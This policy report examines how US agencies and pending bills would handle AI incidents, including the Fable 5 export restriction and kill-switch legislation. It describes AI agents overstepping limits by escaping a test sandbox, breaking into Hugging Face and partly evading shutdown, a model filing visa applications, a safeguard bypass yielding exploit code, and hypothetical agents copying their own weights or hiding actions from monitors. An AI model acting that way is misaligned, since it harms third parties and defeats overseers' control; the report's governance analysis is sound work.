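The choice of the Treasury also drew criticism. Large banks were among the first users of Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking skills, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent became one of the most active officials on AI after its announcement. That explains the choice, but the department lacks experience in coordinating repairs. Moussouris said that researchers and software makers had built trust with the CERT Coordination Center over decades and had working relationships with CISA, while the Treasury had no such ties. Alex Stamos,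 a security executive, argued that Congress had given the job to CISA and that the administration should restaff the agency instead of recreating it elsewhere.

The clearinghouse has a more basic limit for AI incidents, which is that it collects reports of flaws, not events. In early July, OpenAI told the maker of its package server about a flaw but told no one outside the company what its agents had done. Gold Eagle would have been a suitable place to report the flaw if it had been open, but it has no evident procedure for reports about how agents behave. Such a report could have warned other companies.

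Matthew Mittelsteadt of IAPS has proposed expanding the clearinghouse into an exchange where AI developers and cloud companies would share signals from their networks to detect and disrupt malicious agents. This would make the clearinghouse, now a repair service, more like a response body. The exchange would still depend on a company recognising its own agents as a danger, which OpenAI's staff did not do when they received the June alert.

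### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the AI "Super Intelligence Force" at the start of October, days after he met the heads of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). He said it would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, Fortune reported.

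Four officials lead it: Jay Clayton, the chair; Emil Michael of the Pentagon; Scott Kupor, who runs the Office of Personnel Management; and Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in 2025. None of them comes from CISA, the Department of Homeland Security or Commerce.

The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which by Stan's account started a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle AI. That period ends on 12 February 2027. Clayton and Cairncross run a working group on the accord that AI chief executives signed at the White House in September. Trump has called this pledge "morally binding". The Force also asked the president's science advisers for a report on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". AI-caused incidents would most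 likely fall under the third area.

Its first case was the Anthropic test model that had filed visa applications. The leaders warned the industry against late notification as well as "inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". Corrective action is harder to enforce than notification, which takes only a phone call, because somebody has to inspect the company's repair and decide whether it is adequate. No federal body clearly has that job.

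The older rules also handle the visa case badly. Filling in a public form does not obviously jeopardise a computer, so the event may not have been a cyber incident under PPD-41. A White House group with senior members could take it up at once without settling that question. But such a group can handle only a few cases, and it has no technicians to send and, so far, no legal powers of its own. Unless the government extends it, the group will also have ended by March and could not help a developer who reports an incident then.

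### Staff, money and leadership

CISA has the broadest response duties of these agencies and the most visible losses, including about a third of its staff. By June 2026 it was on its third acting director and had not recently had a Senate-confirmed director, according to Horizon. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the administration had also ended an important mechanism for working with industry and frozen many partnerships with infrastructure operators. In August the acting director, Nick Andersen, was urging companies to use "ruthless prioritization" in their repairs, according to *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. If several victims of an AI agent ask CISA for help in the same week, it may have to choose which to help first.

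The other civilian offices are small or new to the subject. The National Cyber Director has a few dozen staff and lost some of his AI specialists in the weeks before Horizon's June guide. The Treasury had little to do with AI policy before the spring of 2026, and Horizon could name only the offices likely to handle its new work. The NSA is much better staffed, with one of the government's deepest groups of technical cyber experts. But it has no general duty to help private companies recover, and the agency that PPD-41 makes responsible for helping victims is short of people.

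The executive order expands a hiring programme for cybersecurity specialists, and NSPM-11 calls for a reserve of outside AI experts whom agencies could bring in when needed. O'Brien supports a reserve but warns that hiring and security clearance move too slowly for a crisis, so the government would need to clear its experts in advance. Kupor's agency is in charge of both programmes, and this may be the most practical way his seat on the Force can help with incident response.

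### Leaving CISA out of the task force's leadership

There is a reasonable case for leaving CISA out of the Force's leadership. The Force has four months to agree on policy, and a small group of senior officials can decide faster than one that includes every agency. CISA's acting director would have less influence in that group than a permanent director, and taking part would use time that the depleted agency needs for its daily work. Cairncross already helps run one of the working groups and could speak for civilian cyber defence.

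The case against is stronger on reporting. If Michael designs the new channel for developers without CISA, which is due to receive infrastructure operators' reports, the government could be slow to match a developer's report with a victim's. It is unclear whether CISA's staff take part in the working groups. The Force could keep its four leaders and still avoid much of the problem by giving CISA a formal part in designing the reporting system.

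### Evaluating models inside an intelligence agency

The NSA's authority to decide which models count as "covered" is also disputed. OpenAI and others in the industry have argued that a civilian agency should do the evaluation, and OpenAI has pressed for CAISI to have a more central role.

The NSA has advantages in testing AI models. Its staff know how skilled attackers work, so they can judge whether a model's score would matter against an actual target. They can use secret information about weaknesses in American systems, and they work in facilities that can protect an unreleased model. A classified benchmark is also harder for developers to train their models towards, and keeping it secret avoids giving attackers a list of useful techniques.

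Secrecy causes problems after an incident, though. A hospital that an AI agent has broken into cannot read a classified evaluation, and an outside engineer cannot check whether the evaluators missed something. Theo Bearman of IAPS criticised the benchmarking process for having no apparent role for independent evaluators, who might help the government keep up with the number of new models. The NSA's director also has a conflict of interest because he commands US Cyber Command, which runs military operations in cyberspace. He has reasons both to want a model with strong hacking skills and to worry about one.

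The benchmark also measures only cyber capabilities. CAISI's remit includes biology as well, and it already has voluntary agreements with frontier developers. The Congressional Research Service notes that earlier agreements gave NIST access to major models from OpenAI and Anthropic before and after release. An investigator would need access after release to reproduce a failure. A third possibility is the Department of Energy's national laboratories, which have secure facilities and experts on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. In mid-2025, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, suggested the department as one possible place to evaluate those risks.

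The NSA and CAISI could share this work, since the NSA's AI Security Center already works with CAISI on evaluations. The NSA could keep the tests that depend on classified information, while CAISI could keep its access to the models and write an unclassified summary of what each one can do. CISA could then give that summary to an affected party on the first day of an incident.

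## Who can order a model restricted or shut off

No federal body has a clear, general power to order a developer to shut off a dangerous AI model. The Commerce Department came close to exercising one in June 2026, when it used export controls against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and the company withdrew the model worldwide within hours. But the legal basis was doubtful, and a similar order would have done little about a model used only in-house, like the OpenAI prototype that attacked Hugging Face a month later. Bills now before Congress would create such a power.

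### The Fable 5 restriction

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it, for cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one.

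*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the two sides' conflicting accounts of what happened next. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic described the weakness as narrow and the vulnerabilities as minor, and said other public models could find them too.

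On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring all foreign nationals from using its Fable and Mythos models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its older models remained available. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it had deployed Fable 5 to "hundreds of millions of people".

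Over the next two weeks Anthropic reviewed the report with the government and Amazon and trained a new filter. The filter blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and quick notice of serious weaknesses.

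On the public evidence, the government had good reason to ask for a repair but not to force a worldwide withdrawal. Anthropic found that every other model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration. The company has an interest in that result, but Katie Moussouris, a vulnerability expert to whom Anthropic chose to show Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). By Anthropic's account, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. The government has not published contrary evidence, though it may hold some that it cannot release.

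Much of the criticism concerned the process. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* objected that Commerce had not explained the threat, what would end the restriction or why it had singled out one company. Rozenshtein pointed out that barring foreign staff could exclude some of the researchers needed for the repair. The restriction also fitted poorly with the administration's plans. Horizon noted that neither of the June directives on AI security mentioned export controls or gave a task to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce office that administers them. Executive Order 14409 had ruled out using its early-access scheme to create a licensing requirement, but ten days later Commerce imposed such a requirement through export controls.

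Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher whom Kahn quoted, had less sympathy for Anthropic. He said that a company that kept describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it. Anthropic had argued that an earlier Mythos model was too dangerous for broad release. Two days before the letter, according to Quartz (2026), it also published a framework asking Congress to let the government block or delay deployments that pose catastrophic risks. Anthropic's objection was that Commerce had acted without a fair and transparent statutory process.

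### Whether export law allows such an order

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence to export something, effective immediately. The department had often used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but never to restrict access to an AI model.

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Commerce relied partly on a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, although the order covered almost all foreigners. Commerce also cited a law that permits interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

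The main legal dispute is whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. Export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country. Handing over a model's weights would probably qualify. But Fable 5 users receive only the model's answers, and the Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department's best reply is that foreign laboratories can send a model huge numbers of questions and train a copy on the answers. The essay persuasively responds that people can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the rules on releases inside the country don't cover finished programs.

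Rozenshtein found the government's authority plausible, partly because some of a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology if they helped someone build hacking tools. But he wrote the day before the letter became public, and Commerce had restricted the models, not particular answers. He also noted that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, so a court may never decide whether it had the authority to impose them.

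Export controls are weakest against a model that has no outside users. Commerce could bar a developer's foreign employees from accessing the weights, but American employees could keep running the model. Such an order in July would not have stopped OpenAI's prototype, and it might have left fewer engineers to work out what the prototype was doing.

### Other ways to stop a model

The developer can usually act fastest, and it can stop an internal model as easily as a public one. The government can ask it to restrict a model, as it did in June when it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). But a request works only if the developer agrees that there is a problem and knows where the model is running. In July, OpenAI missed one version of its prototype when it shut down the rest.

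A court can order a company to stop using a model, even one used only inside the company, and a judge can act within a day in an emergency. Someone must first bring a case and show that the developer has probably broken a law. Federal computer fraud law lets victims ask for such an order, but it mainly concerns intentional intrusions, and nobody at OpenAI intended the July breach. State attorneys general might rely on consumer protection law instead. Victims and attorneys general would both need to know whose model caused the incident, and Hugging Face did not learn this until after the attack had ended.

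The president's emergency economic powers, which support most US sanctions, reach further than export law in that they cover dealings in property in which a foreigner has an interest. The Treasury has already used them to restrict some cloud services to Russia. But Congress barred their use against "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers. According to Harvard Law Review, this route is even legally weaker than export controls. It would be weaker still against an American company that runs its own model on its own computers, because there might be no foreign interest to regulate.

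### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican behind the AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced a bill that directly addresses shutdown. The U.S. House of Representatives lists it as H.R. 9917, introduced on 23 July. The draft is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach, although the law firm Faegre Drinker described the bill as a response to hacks by rogue models in *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026).

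Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), large AI companies would have to be able to stop a model, cut off its users and suspend individual accounts. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, could order any of these steps after finding that a "covered incident" had occurred. That means one of four things:

- an AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
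- its unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage
- it hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls loss of control.

The developer could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and would get an answer within five days, but it would have to obey in the meantime. It could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington. Ignoring an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

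The bill's main weakness is that it excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents were taking a structured test when they broke into Hugging Face. CISA could argue that the test ended when the agents left their controlled environment, but it should not have to establish this during an attack. The bill also covers only companies that sell access to AI and earn at least $500 million a year from it, so it would not cover a developer that kept all its models for internal use. OpenAI would qualify through its public products, and an order could then probably cover its unreleased models too.

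The bill would not have justified the Fable 5 order, because researchers had found a weakness but no covered incident had happened.

### The FRONTIER Act

The main safety bill before Congress is the FRONTIER Act, sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Unlike California's SB 53, it would make developers report stolen weights and loss of control even if nobody was hurt, so Commerce might learn of a danger in time to act.

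The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets out the following procedure:

1. The secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the secretary can skip this if the danger is too close.
2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The secretary must decide the case within 30 days of the request and has to justify the order.
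3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To continue the restriction, the secretary must make a full written finding and issue a final order.
4. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding.

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that certain kinds of AI conduct will cause harm above the same thresholds as SB 53. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" risk of that kind. Read literally, this standard is less strict than it sounds, because the risk has to exist now but the disaster need not be close.

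Judicial review is the bill's weak point because courts could not review a provisional order until the secretary had issued a final one. The Fable 5 restriction lasted 18 days, so under this bill it could have begun and ended without any judge examining it. An exception allows constitutional challenges to the statute or the secretary's authority, but it might not cover a company's claim that a particular order punished it for its views.

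This would also be the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would discourage improvised orders like the one in June but might not prevent them, since an administration could give another reason for restricting a model. Commerce's letter, for example, cited a rule about military intelligence.

### Anthropic's draft

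On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. It covers risks on the same scale as the FRONTIER Act, but only if they come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The main difference is that Commerce would have to persuade a federal court that the danger was imminent, instead of issuing the order itself.

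Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, describes how hard it could be to get a court to block a model under Anthropic's draft bill. The court would decide every question without deferring to Commerce or to the independent evaluators who examine the developer's models. It would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, pointed out that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model running. The draft would also stop state courts and legislatures from suspending a model over catastrophic risk, which could remove an existing way to suspend models without adding a quick replacement. Hashim found some improvements on the FRONTIER Act, including provisions on company security and on failures to contain a model.

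Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft bill turned ideas the company had promoted for months into legislative text and did not include everything Anthropic wanted (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). He promised to revise the wording on state laws.

| | Export controls, as used in June | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
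|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce | Homeland Security, through CISA | Commerce | A federal court, at Commerce's request |
| What they must find | A national security reason under export law | A covered incident has happened | An imminent catastrophic risk | An imminent catastrophic risk |
| When an order can take effect | At once | At once | At once, for up to 45 days | After the court rules |
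| Court review | By lawsuit afterwards | Available once the order exists | Only after a final order | Before any order |
| Models used only in-house | Foreign employees' access only | Probably, if the developer also sells AI | Yes | Apparently, since it covers "use" |
| Status | Lifted on 30 June | Introduced in the House | In House committee | Not introduced |

LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Like the AI Kill Switch Act, it will lapse in early January unless both chambers pass it. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) cited congressional sources in September who said that only a separate Senate bill had a chance of passing before 2027. Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and the majority leader, John Thune, were still preparing that bill.

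In their December count of serious bills, Hashim, Irwin and Ford describe the FRONTIER Act as leaving stronger state laws in place. But the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Trahan lists SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 as laws that the July text was meant to displace. The sponsors may have changed this provision since July.

### Speed against a high legal bar

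Supporters of emergency powers want them in place before a crisis. One supporter argued, in a statement published by Rep. Lieu's office, that no law guarantees that a company can shut down a system that malfunctions or escapes control. The July agents spread across Hugging Face's servers within about two days. If they had attacked hospitals, and OpenAI had denied that its models were responsible, the attack could have ended before Commerce filed its court petition.

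But the government can't order a shutdown until it knows about an incident. There is no public record of any federal body learning about the July attack while it was under way, so a faster order would not have helped. A mistaken shutdown also harms every business and public service that depends on the model. The AI Kill Switch Act partly accounts for this risk by having Homeland Security consider milder steps, such as slowing a model, disabling one capability or moving its users to an earlier version.

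The argument for a high legal bar rests largely on how the government has treated Anthropic. In February President Trump told agencies to stop using the company's models after a dispute over military contracts, and the Pentagon then declared it a "supply chain risk". According to Faegre Drinker, federal judge Rita Lin ruled in August that this designation was unconstitutional retaliation. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had publicly celebrated the Fable 5 restriction, which shows why a developer would want a judge involved, although it does not prove that Commerce shared his motives. The Cato Institute also objects on free speech grounds, because the government effectively shut down a widely used source of information without a public explanation.

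A judge can protect a company without having to approve every order in advance. Congress could let Commerce issue a short, narrow order immediately and require a court to review it within a week, with the government carrying the burden of proof. The FRONTIER Act already lets Commerce issue such orders. Anthropic's draft provides for an independent court, but the court would act too late in a fast-moving attack.

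Narrow orders need an agreed way to judge severity. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) proposes that CAISI and the NSA test each reported weakness in a model's safeguards and rate how widely it works, how long it lasts in use, what it unlocks and how many people could obtain it. The response could then range from repairing the weakness to cutting off public access. Anthropic is drafting a similar scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Either scale might have led to a milder response to Fable 5. But both measure what an attacker gains from a weakness, so neither would have rated the July breach, which had no attacker.

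Someone also has to check that the model is off. The AI Kill Switch Act would have Homeland Security verify this through audits, system data or inspections, and the FRONTIER Act would automatically extend an order to modified versions of the model. OpenAI's leftover version in July supports having both provisions.

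## Where the present assignments leave an AI incident without a lead

In most serious AI incidents, the existing rules assign one agency to help the victims and another to look for a culprit, but they rarely assign one to deal with the model's developer. How much this matters depends on the kind of incident, so this section applies the rules to several kinds.

### Four test incidents

- The intrusion: a developer's agents break into another company's systems without anyone telling them to, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.
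- The theft: someone copies the weights of a frontier model from the developer's servers. The developer finds out before the thief has used the copy.
- The disruption: a hospital or power company lets an AI agent control some of its equipment, and the agent shuts down something that patients or customers need. Nobody has broken in.
- The release: a person follows a model's advice to make a dangerous pathogen and releases it in a city.

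Intrusions are no longer rare. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have all disclosed them. According to *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026), many researchers at these companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer.

The theft, the disruption and the release are hypothetical, but the disruption is easy to imagine. Many utilities already use AI to warn staff of equipment problems. In *The president has called for AI leadership. Here’s the mission*, Cilluffo and Sellers (2026) point out that an agent with authority to change settings could fail, exceed that authority or come under an attacker's influence. In the worst case, they write, operators would be unable to restore power and telephone service.

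The table shows who would respond under PPD-41 and the agencies' ordinary powers. It assumes officials rate any cyber incident as significant, because PPD-41 names no lead agencies below that level. The sector agencies come from the Obama administration's annex to the directive.

| | The intrusion | The theft | The disruption | The release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it a cyber incident? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the agent acts through a network | Probably not |
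| Threat response | FBI | FBI | FBI, until it rules out sabotage | FBI, under criminal law and not PPD-41 |
| Asset response | CISA, for the company that the agents entered | CISA, for the developer | CISA, for the operator | None; health agencies help the victims |
| Intelligence support | Office of the Director of National Intelligence | The same | The same, until the FBI rules out sabotage | No lead under PPD-41 |
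| Sector agency | Homeland Security, if the company belongs to the information technology sector | Homeland Security | Health and Human Services for a hospital, Energy for a power network | Health and Human Services, in its public health role |
| Who deals with the developer | Nobody by name | FBI and CISA, which treat it as the victim | Nobody by name | FBI, for evidence about the suspect |
| Who informs the public | Mainly the company that the agents entered | Mainly the developer | Mainly the operator | Health officials and police |

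### Whether the cyber rules apply

The disruption is the hardest to classify because official definitions differ. PPD-41 covers events that endanger "physical or virtual infrastructure controlled by computers", which includes a circuit breaker that an agent opens by mistake. But the October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA lists unauthorised control of physical equipment as an example of an incident outside the cyber domain. The guidance also cites the definition in federal information security law, under which an incident either endangers a system "without lawful authority" or breaks a law or a security policy. If a hospital's agent made a harmful decision while staying within its written permissions, the resulting event could meet the PPD-41 definition but not the statutory one.

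CISA used another definition in its first AI exercise. According to SecurityWeek, an incident had to both endanger the AI system or connected systems and disrupt the AI system's behaviour enough to need intervention. This definition fits the disruption but not the theft, because a model keeps working normally after someone copies it.

PPD-41's definition of a cyber incident governs the choice of lead agency, and it is broad enough to cover a stopped ventilator. But a duty officer who has read only the newer guidance might decide that the stopped ventilator is not a cyber matter and not call the other agencies.

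The release probably falls outside PPD-41, because nobody's computer is in danger. The directive does say a cyber incident may include a weakness in a system's "internal controls" that an attacker could exploit, and a trick that gets past a model's safeguards might qualify. But that reading is strained, and it doesn't apply if the person simply asked and the model answered.

### Threat response when there is no adversary

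If nobody directed the agents, the FBI has no attacker to pursue, but its task of finding other victims may matter more than usual. War on the Rocks noted that in two of the three intrusions Anthropic disclosed after the Hugging Face breach, the affected organisations had not detected the intrusion themselves. The FBI could look for such organisations even if nobody intended harm.

The FBI is therefore useful at the start of an intrusion, when nobody knows who is behind it. If it concludes that no person was, it has less reason to continue, even if the AI agents are still running, because a prosecution is unlikely. Criminal liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, requires a specific intent to enter a computer without authorisation, according to Johnson (2026), in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*. In many of this year's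 cases, no human asked the agent to hack anything. PPD-41 doesn't require the FBI to stop, but it also doesn't assign anyone to take over.

Senator Josh Hawley has suggested changing the act so that developers are criminally liable for hacks by their agents. That would give the FBI a suspect, but the suspect would be the company whose logs and engineers everyone else needs, and its lawyers would have more reason to deny access to both.

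In the hospital disruption, the lack of an adversary is much less of a problem. The hospital knows which agent shut down its equipment and can disconnect it, so the FBI can leave once it has ruled out sabotage.

The theft of a model's weights fits the FBI's role almost perfectly if a human thief is responsible. Under the October guidance, developers should pay particular attention to channels through which agents could copy a model's weights. If an agent sent its own weights to an outside server, the developer would lose control of the model just as it would in a theft, but the FBI would again have nobody to arrest.

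### Asset response at the wrong address

In asset response, CISA helps the affected party, which in an intrusion is not where the problem started. If CISA had gone to Hugging Face in July, most of the urgent work there would have ended by about 13 July, when the company's staff removed the intruder. OpenAI's evaluation was still running six days later, but asset response would not normally have taken CISA to OpenAI to find out why the agents had left their sandbox or what else they were attacking.

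On a more generous reading of the rules, CISA could have offered OpenAI help as a second affected party, because the agents had also taken over OpenAI's package server. But CISA's technicians would have been there to secure the server. Finding out why the agents behaved as they did takes different skills and requires running the model again with the same instructions and tools.

At present, developers choose private organisations to investigate AI incidents. Johnson's article on the October guidance reports criticism that OpenAI and Anthropic depend too heavily on a few little-known groups, such as METR and Redwood Research, and should use established incident response firms. The two companies do depend too heavily on these groups, but using incident response firms is probably not the remedy. OpenAI did hire one, CrowdStrike, and security firms are not obviously better at explaining why a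 model cheats. The bigger weakness is that the developer decides who examines the incident and which days they can look at. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which might have examined the causes independently, no longer has any members.

The disruption has a similar problem, with more companies involved. The agent might combine one company's model with another company's medical software. CISA can help the hospital restore its equipment, and PPD-41 also directs it to look for other organizations with the same weakness. But CISA would depend on the suppliers to tell it which other hospitals use the agent. It may also be unclear which company should fix the fault, since NIST still lists the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work.

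In the theft case, CISA could at least work out how the thief got in and warn other developers with the same weakness. But the people in most danger are those the thief could attack with the model, and they may have no connection with AI. PPD-41 directs responders to consider wider effects on a sector or region, which gives CISA a basis for warning these people. CISA would need to know what the stolen model can do to decide whom to warn. The NSA might have tested the model, but only if the developer had volunteered it for testing.

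Under PPD-41, officials defer to affected parties, which makes such a warning less likely because a developer that has just lost its most valuable model has strong reasons to keep quiet. In the theft, officials should be quick to use the directive's exception and make their own statement.

### No sector agency for developers

No department is responsible for AI developers as a sector. The gap is smaller than it seems, because Homeland Security, which is responsible for the information technology sector, could take the sector seat in a Unified Coordination Group, and Commerce could bring in CAISI.

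Knowledge is harder to supply at short notice. Under PPD-41, the sector agency generally coordinates the government's efforts to understand how an incident affects the sector's business and operations. Health and Human Services can do this for a hospital because it works with hospitals all year. To do the same for an AI developer, an agency would need to know what the developer's unreleased models can do, which companies rely on its products and whom to call at night. In July CNAS pointed out that no government body oversees the abilities of models that developers use only internally, and that national security experts have no established channel for assessing them.

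CAISI is the natural place for that knowledge. It has working relationships with the main developers, but CNAS put its annual funding at about $10 million, compared with roughly $88 million for the British AI Security Institute. Making AI a critical infrastructure sector would give a federal department a formal relationship with developers, but it would not by itself pay for the experts.

The White House's Super Intelligence Force has access to the companies' leaders, but experts have warned that it could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*). That would matter most in the disruption, where a hospital or utility needs help from people who understand its equipment and people who understand the model.

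### Severity that depends on harm

A cyber incident's severity depends partly on the harm it is likely to cause, so officials could rate the theft at Level 3 or higher before the thief attacks anyone, if someone can show that the model is dangerous.

An intrusion that is unlikely to do much more damage may still be alarming, because the agents might have revealed a new ability or shown that the developer's monitoring didn't work. Arnold and Llerena argue that the duty to report should depend on which information would most change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. They would have the duty cover unexpected events, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security.

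They proposed this for reports, but officials could use the same idea to judge severity. Arnold and Llerena also list questions from Stephen Casper, an AI researcher, that would make a good start:

- How hard was the sandbox to escape?
- Did the instructions and incentives push the agents towards this behaviour?
- How did their safeguards differ from those on public models?
- How much time and effort did it take to stop them?

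The answers are mixed for the July breach. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards, so the breach is weaker evidence of danger from its public products. But the agents got out repeatedly, even after OpenAI rebuilt the package server, and the company took days to notice the attack. A rating based on damage at Hugging Face would not account for either point.

If incidents were rated only by what they reveal, senior officials would have to form coordination groups for too many of them. If there really were hundreds of escapes this summer, many were probably informative but did no damage. It would be better to make two separate judgements. Harm, including likely harm, should decide how urgently the government responds, and what the incident reveals should decide whether someone investigates it. Guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA would allow this, since it suggests that the severity of a control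 incident may depend on both what the agent did and the effect on other systems, but the agencies have not yet written a scoring method.

### Harm outside computer networks

In the release, the FBI would investigate a crime and Health and Human Services would lead the medical response. These are the right agencies, and they can begin without knowing that a model was involved. They might not learn that until weeks later, when investigators find conversations with the model on a suspect's laptop.

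The FBI could then get the suspect's records from the developer. Someone also has to test whether the model's advice made a real difference, check whether other users received the same advice, and find out whether competing models would give it too, but these tasks are less clearly the FBI's job. CAISI is the best candidate for them, since it already works with developers on biology, but no public rule requires the FBI to contact it.

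PPD-41 does connect cyber responders with other emergency managers in two ways. Its annex provides for a joint group when there is physical damage, and it tells the White House's Cyber Response Group to work with two sister groups, on counterterrorism and domestic resilience, when an incident needs a broader response. These links would help a great deal in the disruption. But both require a significant cyber incident, so they would not automatically include AI specialists in the response to the release.

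State law might not require the developer to come forward either. A release that killed ten people would probably fall below the state laws' threshold for catastrophic harm, so the developer could recognise its model's advice in the news and have no clear duty to tell anyone.

Most AI-caused incidents outside computer networks will be far smaller, like the false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police. No national plan covers such incidents, and most don't need one as long as the developer tells the people affected and someone keeps a record.

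### The view that existing agencies are enough

Many Republicans and industry groups think the government already has the powers it needs and should use them. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, told a House hearing on 2 December that he wanted to know where existing laws fall short before considering new ones, according to Johnson's report. He warned that if a rule takes two or three years to write, the technology may have changed by the time it is finished.

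At the same hearing, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a non-profit, argued that incidents like the July breach "trace back to human decisions", because people designed the sandboxes, issued the credentials and supervised the tests. On this view, an "autonomous" hack is much like any other industrial accident. The law can require operators to take reasonable care, and agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can investigate companies that mislead the public.

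Recent federal work supports part of this case. On 30 November CISA warned about tools that use AI agents to carry out attacks. *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) reported CISA's finding that these tools make attacks faster and more numerous but exploit the same weaknesses by the same methods. A day later the FBI director promoted Countershift, a six-step approach meant to help organisations prepare for intrusions and report them sooner. Neither agency had to wait for an AI law. Experts consulted for *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) also thought familiar security and policy measures could largely control the risks.

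CISA describes its draft national response plan as a flexible structure rather than step-by-step instructions, because every incident is different. A capable official could therefore invite CAISI into a coordination group now.

The shortage of people goes beyond CISA's losses. CNAS cites recommendations from three think tanks that CAISI should have between $59 million and $100 million a year, several times its present budget. A new agency would compete with CISA and CAISI for the same few specialists. Much useful preparation also requires no new powers. CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) recommended joint exercises with companies, contingency plans for particular AI scenarios and closer links among the agencies that would respond. It also recommended making CAISI the lead agency for AI risks. One can therefore believe that the agencies have enough legal authority and still think the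 president should decide which of them should lead.

This view holds for the theft. The FBI would pursue the thief, CISA would help the victim, and the intelligence agencies would look for a foreign buyer. These agencies mainly need more staff, a way to learn quickly what the model can do, and the willingness to warn people when the developer would prefer that they stay silent.

It also holds for the emergency stage of the disruption, because the operator, CISA and the sector department can restore the service together. It is less convincing about the model itself, which may be running in other hospitals the next morning. Cilluffo and Sellers say that giving the responsible body clear objectives, authority and accountability matters more than which body it is. That is fair, but they also want designated authorities to be able to limit or suspend dangerous AI development, and no federal body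 has a clear, general power to do that today.

In the case of the release, existing agencies can treat the sick and catch the culprit. They could probably also examine the model if CAISI had more money and the FBI had instructions to involve it. A written agreement between CAISI and the FBI might fill most of this small gap.

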